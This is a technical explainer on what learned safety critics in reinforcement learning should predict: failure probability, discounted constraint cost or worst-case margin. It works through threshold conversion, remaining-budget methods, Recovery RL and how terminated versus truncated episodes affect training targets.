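# What a learned safety critic should predict: failure probability, expected cost or worst-case margin

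## What a safety critic is and how its threshold is used

A safety critic is a learned function that scores how dangerous an action would be in a given state of the world. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to control something, such as a walking robot, a racing car or the outflow of a tank in a chemical plant. The agent proposes an action, the critic scores it, and the software compares the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the software either blocks the action or penalizes the agent's way of behaving during training.

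Researchers have trained such critics to predict the probability that the system will eventually fail, the expected total cost of constraint violations, or the worst safety margin the system will reach. A score of 0.1 means a 10% chance of failure in the first case and 0.1 units of expected cost in the second. In the third, it means the system will enter the failure zone by a small margin.

### States, policies, values and backups

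The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the process is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the process moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) explains that "Markov" means that how the process reached s does not affect what happens next. The state must therefore contain everything relevant. For a car, it must include speed as well as position. After each step the agent also receives a number, called a reward if the designer wants more of it and a cost if the designer wants less.

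A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives each state either one fixed action or a set of probabilities over actions. A value function predicts what the agent can expect from each state onward if it follows π. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it predicts the return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, averaged over chance. The related function Q(s, a) makes the same prediction for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows π. Safety critics have this second form because the software has to score an action before the agent takes it. The policy the agent follows after the scored action is called the continuation policy.

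In the sum, γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an event's weight once for each step into the future. At γ = 0.9, an event ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same event now. At γ = 1, there is no discounting.

Nobody has to wait for the end of an infinite future to compute a value. The Bellman backup works it out from the state's own signal and the values of the states that follow:

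V(s) ← average of [ r + γ V(s′) ]

An algorithm starts with arbitrary values and applies this backup rule repeatedly. The forecast it computes is the rule's fixed point, the value function that the rule leaves unchanged. When the agent does not know the transition probabilities, it uses sampled steps and moves its old estimate a small fraction of the way towards the backed-up value. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) explain in their survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, that a discount factor below 1 makes the backup rule a contraction, which means that each application brings any two value functions closer together. This guarantees that learning has a single fixed point to converge on.

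The same method produces a forecast of danger if the designer uses a danger signal instead of a reward.

### Blocking an action and constraining a policy

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) and *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) each combine both uses of the critic in one method. In the first paper, the agent's only information about danger is a signal from the environment that is 1 when a catastrophic failure occurs and 0 otherwise. A neural network learns from this signal to estimate the probability of failure, and the training rule deliberately pushes its estimates upwards so that it errs on the side of caution.

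The first use is at run time. The agent draws an action from its policy and executes it only if the critic's score Q(s, a) is at most a threshold ε. Otherwise, it draws again. In practice, Bharadhwaj and colleagues let the agent draw 100 times and execute the lowest-scoring action, even if every score is above ε. The threshold therefore influences which action the agent takes but never prevents it from acting. Ganai and colleagues describe other frameworks, in which a learned controller acts while the safety value satisfies the threshold and a separate safety controller takes over when it does not.

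The second use is in training, where the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose average critic score is at most a limit χ. It enforces the limit with a penalty, λ(Q(s, a) − χ). The weight λ grows while the average score is above χ and shrinks while it is below, so a policy that keeps proposing dangerous actions receives an increasingly large penalty.

The two uses are not interchangeable, even with the same critic. A run-time check applies to every action separately, while the training constraint applies to an average over the states and actions that the agent meets, and a policy with a low average can still contain a few very dangerous actions. The numbers differ too. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compute the run-time threshold afresh for each round of training as

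ε = (1 − γ)(χ − average failures per episode in the previous round).

If γ = 0.99, the limit χ is 0.1 and the previous failure rate is 0.05, then ε = 0.0005, which is 200 times smaller than χ. If the previous failure rate is above χ, ε is negative. No probability can be below a negative threshold, so the agent falls back on choosing the available action with the lowest score.

### The three targets

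All three targets depend on a failure set, the states that violate the safety constraint. In each line below, s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the states the system passes through.

- A failure-probability critic predicts the chance that some future state lies in the failure set: P(sₜ is in the failure set for some t).
- A cost critic predicts the expected discounted sum of constraint costs: E[c(s₀) + γc(s₁) + γ²c(s₂) + …].
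- A worst-case critic predicts the largest margin at any future time: max over t of h(sₜ).

The margin h(s) in the last line is a signed measure of distance to failure, negative in safe states and positive in the failure set. With this sign convention, a higher score means more danger for all three critics, and rejection always happens above the threshold.

Control theorists mostly use the opposite sign for the margin. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the target set, which in safety problems is the unsafe set, as the states where a function g is zero or less. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) uses the same convention, so its controller's objective is to maximise the closest distance to the unsafe set. If we set h = −g, the smallest g along a trajectory equals minus the largest h, so maximising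 the smallest g is the same as minimising the largest h.

Definitions of h also differ, less visibly, in how they score safe states. In the survey by Ganai and colleagues, a higher h means more danger, but h is zero in every safe state and rises only once a violation occurs. It therefore measures how bad a violation is, but doesn't distinguish a state just short of failure from one far away from it.

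### Where the targets came from

The cost target comes from operations research. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others below set limits. Safe reinforcement learning adopted this framework by making one of the constrained costs a safety cost. Its limit is a budget that somebody has to choose. Ganai and colleagues consider this a weakness of the framework, since choosing a sensible budget takes tuning or prior familiarity with the environment.

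Geibel and Wysotzki turned to failure probability because they were dissatisfied with using rewards to represent failures. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode when temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to include an explosion in that same measure, for instance when human lives are at stake. A large penalty for exploding will generally teach the agent to avoid it, but the operator can't tell from the size of the penalty how probable an explosion remains. So they adopted Geibel's 2001 definition of a state's risk as the probability that the policy, starting there, ends in an error state. The user sets a ceiling ω on that probability, and the agent looks for the highest return under the ceiling rather than the lowest risk.

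One of their small experiments uses a risk ceiling of 0.13 on a six-by-six grid. Eleven cells along two edges are error states, and two cells are goals, one of them right beside the error states. In 21% of moves, the agent slips in a direction it did not choose. A policy trained for reward alone reaches an average value of 0.46 but leaves two of the 25 non-error cells with a risk above the ceiling. The policy with the least risk keeps all 25 below it, at an average value of 0.442. The algorithm starts from the least-risk policy, gradually gives reward more weight, and ends with a policy between the two that still keeps all 25 cells below the ceiling.

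This notion of risk differs from the one common in finance, where risk means variability of the return. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that reaches the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that reaches the goals as fast as possible, so a limit on variance would not distinguish the two.

The worst-case margin comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that studies which states a system can be driven into. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) illustrates it with two aircraft that count as in collision once they are within five miles of each other horizontally. The method works backwards from those states to find every state from which one aircraft cannot be sure of escaping, however well it steers, if the other acts in the worst possible way. This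 region includes states in which the aircraft have not yet collided but a collision may already be unavoidable. It extends many miles ahead of an aircraft and hardly any distance behind it, because aircraft fly forwards. If the calculation extends far enough into the future, the states outside the region form the safe set, from which some behaviour avoids failure forever.

Bansal and colleagues explain how to use a number to answer the yes-or-no question of whether a system reaches the unsafe set. The analyst optimises the signed distance to the unsafe set and compares the result with zero. The threshold is zero by construction, whereas a person chooses Altman's budgets and the ceiling ω. The classical method requires a lot of computation because it stores values on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up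 to three dimensions and found four or five slow but feasible. That limit led Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, to learn the value instead of computing it on a grid.

### Four futures and one threshold

Suppose an agent is about to take an action whose consequences differ across four systems. Ordinary safe states have a margin of −1, and a failure has a margin of +1.

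| Future | What follows the action | Margin h |
|---|---|---|
| A | The system fails for certain, exactly 20 steps later. | −1 before step 20, +1 at step 20 |
| B | The system fails on the next step with probability 5%, and otherwise never. | +1 at step 1 in 5% of cases, −1 throughout in the others |
| C | At every step, forever, the system has a 0.1% chance of failing. | −1 at each step without a failure, +1 at a failure |
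| D | The system never fails but comes within 0.05 of the failure set at step 20. | −0.05 at step 20, −1 at all other steps |

An operator who tolerates no possibility of failure rejects A, B and C and keeps D. An operator who accepts some risk has to choose a time period as well as a maximum probability of failure. Over the next ten steps, B fails with probability 5% and C with probability about 1%, while A and D are safe, so a limit of 2% rejects only B. Over twenty steps, the same limit rejects A and B, and C just passes. C's accumulated chance of failure overtakes B's at step 52, so C is better than B for a robot that switches off after fifty steps. C is much worse for a robot that runs indefinitely, because a constant chance of failure at each step eventually leads to failure, after a thousand steps on average.

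An engineer who distrusts the model of the system may care more about distance than about probability. A gust of wind that the model leaves out could turn D's near miss into a crash, and a rule that rejects any approach closer than 0.1 rejects D even though nothing in D ever breaks. The engineer must also decide how to treat chance, because B keeps a comfortable margin of −1 in nineteen cases out of twenty and fails in the twentieth. B is as bad as A if judged by its worst outcome, but safer than D if judged by its typical one.

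The table does not show whether the failure at step 20 is inevitable after A. If no later behaviour can prevent it, refusing A is the last chance to avoid it. If it happens only because the continuation policy keeps driving straight, the agent still has most of the twenty steps in which to turn, and refusing A may achieve nothing.

Finally, an owner who pays for repairs wants to know how much damage to expect. The four descriptions are not enough to work this out, because they don't specify the price of a failure or whether C can fail, recover and fail again. D costs the owner nothing unless near misses are also assigned a cost.

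## Adding up expected constraint costs

A cost critic's score is the expected discounted sum of constraint costs:

Q(s, a) = E[c(s₀) + γc(s₁) + γ²c(s₂) + …], where s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

In the simplest case, the cost c is 1 in the failure set and 0 everywhere else. The current state's cost is already known, so we can take it out of the average. Each remaining term contains at least one factor γ. If we take that out too, what remains is the same sum started one step later, and its average is the critic's value for the next state and action. This gives the backup

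Q(s, a) = c(s) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

It is the ordinary Bellman backup with a cost in place of the reward. Many papers also let the cost depend on the action, written c(s, a), which doesn't affect the derivation.

If no single step can cost more than c_max, the discounted sum can't exceed c_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c_max/(1 − γ), a bound that *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) gives for discounted returns in general. With a cost of 1 per violating step and γ = 0.99, the sum lies between 0 and 100. A neural network's predictions don't automatically stay in this range. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) report a cost critic whose predictions drifted to about −800, because training kept pushing the policy toward actions with lower predicted cost and nothing stopped the predictions from falling. They fixed this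 by preventing the critic's predictions from going below zero.

A threshold on such a critic is a budget for average cost. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, and they set the budget at 15 so the car could brush the tyres but not ram them. In their simulated pendulum task, the cost is the speed of rotation, so every movement uses up some of the budget, and no state counts as a failure.

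### What the sum cannot distinguish

Suppose one action leads to a certain violation that lasts one step, and another has a 10% chance of causing a violation that lasts ten steps. Without discounting, both have an expected cost of 1. An operator who wants to avoid failure altogether would much prefer the 10% chance, while one who pays by the minute for time spent in violation would be indifferent. If both violations start at once, a discount factor of 0.99 lowers the expected cost of the uncertain one to 0.96 because its later steps count for slightly less, not because it is less likely.

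The score is not a probability either, because it can exceed 1. With γ = 0.99, a violation that is certain to last from step 5 through step 14 scores γ⁵ + γ⁶ + … + γ¹⁴, or about 9.1, and a permanent violation that starts now scores 100.

The four futures from the previous section show how much the score depends on how long a failure lasts. The table gives their scores at γ = 0.99 with a cost of 1 for each step in the failure set. In one column, the system recovers after a single step, so it can fail repeatedly in future C, and in the other it never recovers.

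| Future | Score if each failure lasts one step | Score if a failure is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| A: certain failure at step 20 | 0.82 | 81.8 |
| B: 5% chance of failure at step 1 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| C: 0.1% chance at every step | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| D: near miss at step 20 | 0 | 0 |

The chance of ever failing is the same in both columns, but a threshold of 1 accepts all four futures if failures last one step and rejects A, B and C if failures are permanent. A designer can remove this difference by ending the episode at the first failure. D scores zero in either case because the sum doesn't include distance.

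If the system in Future C keeps recovering, it fails once every thousand steps on average, so at γ = 1 its expected cost grows without limit. The sum therefore needs a discount factor below 1 unless the episode ends.

### A discounted critic and a limit on the whole episode

Most people who set a safety budget think in totals, such as at most 25 violating steps in a 1,000-step episode. Simsir and colleagues define their constraint this way, as do Vignola and colleagues. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), which introduced a widely used set of simulated safety tasks, instead defines the constrained cost as a discounted sum over an infinite future. A learned critic usually predicts the discounted sum even when the budget is a total, and *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* warns that the limit must be on the same scale as the return it limits.

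Ignoring the discount can cause a large error. If violations are spread evenly over a long episode, a critic with γ = 0.99 outputs 25 when a quarter of the steps are violations. An engineer who compares that output directly with a limit of 25 violations per 1,000 steps would therefore allow about 250, ten times as many as intended.

To convert a total budget d over T steps, assume that the cost is spread evenly, so that each step costs d/T. The discounted sum from the first step is then

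(d/T)(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = d(1 − γᵀ) / ((1 − γ)T).

For d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 2.5. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) derives the same formula and states the assumption that violations occur uniformly. It starts from a permitted rate of violations and drops γᵀ as negligible, so a limit of one dangerous action in ten becomes 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Dropping γᵀ makes almost no difference over 1,000 steps but overstates the threshold by about 9% over 250 steps.

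Simsir and colleagues found the full formula in the released code of ALGD, a method by Cheng and colleagues that they used for comparison. They applied it with a budget of 25 on all ten of their tasks. On most tasks it gave a threshold of 2.50, but on two the agent repeated each action four times and so made only 250 decisions per episode, which raised the threshold to 9.19. The number of violations allowed was the same, but the discount factor applies once per decision, so discounting removes less of the cost when an episode has fewer decisions.

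Real violations tend to come in clusters, for instance when a robot gets stuck in a forbidden area. The next table shows what a critic with γ = 0.99 predicts for three episodes of 1,000 steps, each with 25 violations. The table assumes the critic counts nothing after the last step. The right-hand column matters because many algorithms average the critic's predictions over all the states the agent visits, not just starting states.

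| When the 25 violations happen | Score at the first state | Average score over all states |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 25 steps | 22.2 | 0.30 |
| Spread evenly | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| In the last 25 steps | 0.001 | 2.50 |

All three episodes exactly meet the limit of 25. At the first state, the episode with early violations scores almost nine times the converted threshold of 2.5, while the one with late violations appears to have almost no cost. Averaging over all states removes the second error but understates early violations. No single conversion factor works for all three episodes, because timing changes the discounted score but not the total.

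Other implementations avoid the conversion by comparing the limit with measured costs. The example code in *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library SafePO, sets the limit at 25 and adjusts the penalty weight λ according to the episode's total cost. The cost estimates determine which actions the algorithm discourages, and the measured total determines how strongly. Simsir and colleagues adjust the weight similarly in their own method. They prove that the average measured cost eventually settles at or below the budget if the weight never hits its upper limit, but they point out that this guarantees nothing about any single policy or episode. Their bound also tightens slowly, and with their settings for a simulated running robot, it allows an average cost of 50, twice the budget, after 1,000 adjustments.

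*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a budget d differently, to a per-step limit of d(1 − γ). This is correct if d limits a discounted sum over infinitely many steps. At γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes a limit of 0.25 per step, but an undiscounted total of 25 over 1,000 steps averages only 0.025 per step.

The same paper calls 25 the "native cost limit" of Safety Gymnasium, and both SafePO's example and the experiments by Simsir and colleagues use that number. It is the customary limit for these tasks and was already standard in the older Safety Gym, where Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) used it in their benchmark experiments and made it the default in their released code. ALGD's released code instead sets a budget of 10 over 400 steps for navigation in Safety Gym. The conversion formula happens to turn this into 2.46, nearly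 the same threshold as for 25 over 1,000 steps.

### From an expected count to a probability

Let N be the number of violating steps in an episode. N is at least 1 whenever there is any violation and 0 otherwise, so its average can't be smaller than the probability of a violation:

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[N].

An undiscounted budget of 0.05 expected violations per episode guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation. With a budget of 25, every episode could contain one.

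The bound overstates the risk more when violations last longer or recur, because E[N] equals the probability of a violation multiplied by the average number of violating steps in the episodes that have any. If each of those episodes has one violation lasting a hundred steps, the expected count is a hundred times the probability. The two are close when violations are brief and rare. Over 50 steps, future C with immediate recovery has an expected count of 0.05 and a 4.9% chance of failing at least once. Over 1,000 steps, the expected count is 1 and the probability is 63%, because many of the episodes with a failure have several.

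Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the bound to train robots under a limit δ on the probability of any violation. For an episode with states at times 0 to T, they assign a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, and require the expected total to be zero or less. Subtracting δ/(T + 1) for each of the T + 1 states subtracts δ in all, so the expected total is E[N] − δ. The requirement therefore means that E[N] ≤ δ, and the probability of a violation is then at most δ too. Mestres and colleagues attribute this undiscounted result to Paternain and colleagues (2023).

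The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If δ = 5% and a policy has a 1% chance of a violation that lasts a hundred steps, its expected number of violating steps is 1, twenty times what the condition allows, although its probability of a violation is within the limit. An algorithm that enforces the condition will reject this policy and may end up with a lower reward than it could achieve under the probability limit alone.

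Discounting weakens the guarantee because late violations count for less in the sum than in the probability. Mestres and colleagues show that the probability is then at most δκ, where κ is the average of γ⁻ᵏ over k = 0, …, T. At γ = 0.99, κ is about 1.7 for an episode of 100 steps, so a 5% limit guarantees only that the probability is at most 8.6%. For 500 steps, the length of their humanoid robot's episodes, κ would be about 30 and the bound would be about 150%, which guarantees nothing. Dividing the credit by κ restores the original limit but makes the condition much stricter.

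They nevertheless used γ < 1 in their experiments because it worked better in practice. They also tried constraining the probability directly, with a single signal for whether the whole episode stayed safe, but learning tended to stall, possibly because that signal is sparse. The sum gives the algorithm a signal at every step. Their practical version also reduces the credit for safe states close to the boundary, so near misses like D use up some of the allowance. The humanoid learned to walk with far fewer violations than under PPO, a standard training algorithm without the constraint, and reached a similar final reward. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their proven guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that the experiments don't meet all the assumptions of the proofs.

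*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) argues that a limit on discounted cost can still be a conservative substitute for a limit on failure probability if γ is close enough to 1 and the horizon is modest. The discounted sum includes costs after the horizon, and these can outweigh what discounting removes before it. But if the policy's only violations come just before the horizon, there is no later cost to offset the discounting.

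### Budget already spent

Even if a policy's average cost is within the budget, a single episode can go far over it. Checking each action against a fixed threshold does not prevent this, because the critic predicts only future costs. Suppose the budget is 25 violations, the agent has already had 24, and an undiscounted critic predicts 10 more. The action passes because 10 is below 25, even though the predicted total for the episode is 34 violations. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recalculates the threshold at every step from the remaining budget and time. However, it compares that threshold with the action's immediate cost, so an action that is harmless now but leads to violations later still passes.

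Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, keep the forward-looking critic and add the remaining budget b to the state. The agent then chooses its actions according to both its situation and what it can still afford. Their critic Q* predicts the lowest expected cost achievable after an action, so its continuation policy is the most careful one available. An action is allowed if Q*(s, a) ≤ b. After a step that costs c, the new budget is

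b′ = (b − c)/γ.

The rule divides the remaining budget by γ because the critic discounts costs relative to the present step. When the agent moves forward one step, each future cost counts for 1/γ times as much, so the budget has to grow by the same factor. With b = 10, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the new budget is (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that, in a system without randomness, following this rule is equivalent to respecting the original limit.

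The rule can fail when outcomes are random. For example, without discounting, an action might lead with probability 10% to a state where a cost of 10 is unavoidable, and otherwise to a state from which the agent can avoid all cost. The action's score is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so an agent with a budget of 1 may take it. If the agent lands in the first state, it has a budget of 1 but even the most careful behaviour incurs a cost of 10, so no action passes the check.

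Brahmanage and Kumar therefore replace the exact remainder with

b′ = V*(s′) + (b − Q*(s, a))/γ,

where V*(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the next state. In the example, the agent now receives a budget of 10 after bad luck and 0 after good luck, which averages out at the original 1. It always has an allowed action, and the expected cost stays within the original limit as long as some policy can meet that limit at all. The price is that the limit no longer binds any individual episode, since the unlucky one costs ten times the initial budget. The rule can also exclude some policies that would have met the limit. When nothing is random, it reduces to the exact remainder.

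Brahmanage and Kumar first learn the cost critic from recorded data without using rewards. They then attach randomly chosen budgets to the recorded steps and train a policy on this data to maximize reward, so that one policy can serve many budgets. In a small grid world where they could compute the best possible policy, their policy met the cost limit but earned slightly less reward than the best one when movement was noisy. The gap closed as the noise decreased.

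The average cost was below the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks. On one task, in which a simulated robot has to press buttons, the average was 0.79 of the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10. Costs can't be negative, so a spread that wide means some of the averaged results were far over the limit.

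## Stopping at the first failure turns a sum into a probability

A cost critic's score can exceed 1 because it includes failures after the first. If the episode ends at the first failure, there is at most one failure to count. This convention, called absorbing failure, suits irreversible accidents, such as a robot breaking its leg. It adds one factor to the backup.

Let i(s) be 1 if state s is in the failure set and 0 otherwise. The backup for a failure-probability critic is

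Q(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

In a failure state, the factor (1 − i(s)) is zero and removes the future, so the score is exactly 1. In a safe state, the score is γ times the average score at the next step. If we apply the backup repeatedly along one sequence of states and write iₜ for i(sₜ), we get

i₀ + (1 − i₀) γ i₁ + (1 − i₀)(1 − i₁) γ² i₂ + …

Suppose the first failure comes at step k. Every term before step k is zero because its indicator is zero. The term at step k equals γᵏ. Every later term is zero because it contains the factor (1 − iₖ), which is zero. The total is therefore γᵏ if the system fails and 0 if it never does, so both the total and its expected value lie between 0 and 1.

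At γ = 1, the total is 1 in every run that fails, however late, and 0 in every other run, so its average is the probability of ever failing. With γ below 1, later failures count for less, so the average falls below that probability.

Geibel and Wysotzki proved the undiscounted result for their definition of risk. They add an extra state to the model that follows every terminal state, including error states. The step out of an error state has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, so no episode can incur the cost twice. They apply the cost on leaving the error state rather than on entering it so that the error state itself has the correct risk of 1. A terminal state that is not an error, such as a goal, has a risk of 0.

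In the running example, the undiscounted scores are 1 for A, 0.05 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. These scores are the same whether a failure lasts one step or forever, whereas that difference in duration changed the cost critic's score for A by a factor of 100. A threshold of 0.1 now rejects A and C and accepts B and D.

The score for C follows from the backup. If q is the chance of ever failing from a safe state, then q = 0.001 + 0.999q, and the only solution is q = 1. For a system that can never fail, the backup at γ = 1 becomes q = q, which is true of any number, so the backup alone does not determine the correct value, 0.

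A and C have the same score, although C usually lasts much longer than A, because the probability of ever failing has no deadline.

### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses this critic to decide when a recovery policy should take over from a task policy. The task policy learns only to earn reward, and the recovery policy learns only to lower the critic's score. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. The agent executes that action if its score is at most ε_risk, and otherwise executes one from the recovery policy.

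The formal problem is to maximize the expected return subject to Q_risk(s₀, a₀) ≤ ε_risk, where

Q_risk(s₀, a₀) = Σₜ γ_riskᵗ P(sₜ violates the constraint).

This formula is the discounted cost sum from the previous section with a cost of 1 per violating step. Thananjeyan and colleagues assume that a violation ends the episode, which they treat as equivalent to moving to an absorbing state with no further violations and no reward. Each run can then contain at most one violation, so they conclude that Q_risk with γ_risk = 1 is the probability of a future violation.

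They add that setting ε_risk = 0 as well gives a robust optimal control problem. The agent must then avoid every action that has any chance of leading to a violation, however small. A learned critic can't enforce this limit literally, though. The network in *Recovery RL* ends in a sigmoid, whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so every action would score above zero and the recovery policy would always be in control.

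Before the agent starts its task, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded examples of violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected these by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. In one manipulation task, 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps were violations. Both networks then keep learning from the agent's experience. To avoid underestimating the risk, the method trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher risk estimate. This approach is less pessimistic than Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic, which is deliberately pessimistic.

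The task policy's training data also needs a correction. When the recovery policy overrules a proposed action, the recorded outcome comes from the recovery policy's action instead. Thananjeyan and colleagues replace the executed action in this data with the proposed one, so the task policy can learn that a dangerous proposal leads to whatever the recovery policy does. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

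They tested the method on six simulated tasks. Three involved steering a point around obstacles or through a maze, and a fourth was a maze that the agent saw only as images. In the other two, a robot had to pull one block out from among others without toppling any, in one case while avoiding a moving arm. In a physical task, a surgical robot had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles. A violation ended the episode in every task.

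The experiment compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained agent and five earlier ways of handling constraints, including Srinivasan and colleagues' method. Four of the five used the same pretrained critic as Recovery RL. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how to use a risk score, but it doesn't test whether failure probability is the best score to learn.

The main measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations during training, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method to maximize this ratio. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, averaged over ten runs per task, and about three times as high on the physical robot, over three runs per method. On the simulated block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model did well, while a network that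 chose recovery actions directly did much worse.

They also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. In the maze with known positions and the block task without a moving arm, it was in control for 83% to 98% of them. In those cases, the critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. On the physical obstacle task, the recovery policy was inactive when the violations happened, so the critic had failed to detect the danger.

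The published settings differ considerably between tasks:

| Task | Direct recovery: γ_risk, ε_risk | Planned recovery: γ_risk, ε_risk |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.3 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65, 0.2 | 0.65, 0.2 |
| Maze | 0.5, 0.15 | 0.5, 0.15 |
| Block extraction | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.85, 0.35 |
| Block extraction with moving arm | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.85, 0.25 |
| Maze from images | 0.65, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.05 |
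| Physical obstacle avoidance | 0.55, 0.05 | not run |

(The paper prints the direct-recovery entry for the image maze as "0.65, 0, 1". This is almost certainly a slip for 0.65 and 0.1, the values that the comparison methods used on that task.)

None of the experiments used γ_risk = 1, so none of these thresholds is an upper bound on the probability of ever failing. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that when γ_risk was too high, high scores spread so far from the obstacles that the critic's scores for safe and unsafe states barely differed.

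In a sensitivity test on the block task, the Recovery RL paper held γ_risk fixed and varied the threshold ε_risk. Recovery RL completed the task with relatively few violations over a range of thresholds, while three of the comparison methods were sensitive to the weight of their safety penalty. This result is encouraging, but the test covers only one task, and changes in a threshold and in a penalty weight have no common scale. The best thresholds in the table range from 0.05 to 0.35, so a value that works on one task may not work on another.

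Srinivasan and colleagues used the same backup, with a default discount factor of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. In one of their tasks, an agent whose movements are partly random can reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route around them. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 made the agent accept more risk and take the bridge instead of the longer route. They describe 0.2 as a maximum failure probability, but they list a discount factor of 0.65 for this task, so the real chance of falling in could be higher.

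### For a 0/1 signal, the sum is already a maximum

The failure-probability backup adds its terms, whereas a worst-case critic takes the larger of the present margin and the future one. That looks like a basic difference, but it disappears when the signal can only be 0 or 1. Let x stand for γE[Q(s′, a′)], which lies between 0 and 1. Then

i + (1 − i)x = max{i, x}.

We can prove this by checking both values of i. If i = 0, the left side is x and the right side is max{0, x}, which equals x because x is not negative. If i = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is max{1, x}, which equals 1 because x is at most 1.

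The proof needs both conditions. If a designer gives near misses a signal of 0.5 and x is also 0.5, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while the maximum is 0.5. The signal acts as a 50% chance that the episode ends there in failure when it is used in the sum, but as a level of danger when it is used in the maximum. The two forms also differ if a network's predictions fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If x is wrongly 1.3 in a failure state, the sum is still 1, but the maximum is 1.3. A sigmoid output prevents this error.

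At γ = 1, a failure-probability critic therefore predicts the expected value of the largest indicator the system reaches, max over t of i(sₜ). It still differs from a worst-case critic in its signal and in how it handles chance. An indicator gives D the same score as a system that never comes near failure, while a margin shows that D came within 0.05 of failure. The failure-probability critic averages over possible next states, whereas a critic that assumes the worst outcome takes the highest score among them. Even with the same 0/1 signal, taking the highest score instead of the average raises B's score from 0.05 to 1.

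The same probability can be written using a product. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) assigns 1 to each safe state and 0 to each unsafe state, then multiplies these numbers along the trajectory. The product is 1 only if every state is safe, so its average is the probability of a safe trajectory, and 1 minus that average is the failure probability. The paper's introduction describes the critic's output as the probability of an unsafe trajectory, but by the paper's definition a high output means safety.

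Mhamed and Gu also apply the product to cost budgets. They call a state unsafe once the accumulated cost exceeds a set limit, and they include the running cost in the state so that it is part of the critic's input. The critic then predicts the probability that an episode stays within its budget, which a forecast of average cost can't provide.

### Data that record the wrong ending

The derivation assumes that the training data show why each episode ended. A system may have failed or completed its task, or an experimenter may have stopped it at a time limit. At γ = 1, the last step should have the following targets:

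| What the last step led to | Training target |
|---|---|
| A failure | 1 |
| A completed task, after which the system can't fail | 0 |
| A time limit that the experimenter set for convenience | Q(s′, a′), as on any ordinary step |

Software has often failed to distinguish these cases. OpenAI Gym, for years a standard interface between learning programs and simulated environments, used a single "done" signal for every ending. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes its successor, which has separate signals for termination, when the state itself gives a reason to stop, and truncation, when the cutoff is arbitrary. Gym did store the reason in a side field, but according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, many implementations ignored it and treated all endings alike. The newer termination signal still covers both success and failure, so a safety critic needs a separate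 failure indicator.

Suppose an engineer sets i = 1 whenever an episode is done. A simulated walker's episode ends when it falls, but it also ends after 1,000 steps, so the engineer's data record a perfect walk as a failure. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) explains that some simulated robots, such as Ant and Humanoid, have both kinds of ending, while HalfCheetah has only the time limit. On HalfCheetah, every recorded "failure" would be a timeout. At γ = 1, the backup carries these false failures back to the start, and since every episode ends, all four futures score 1.

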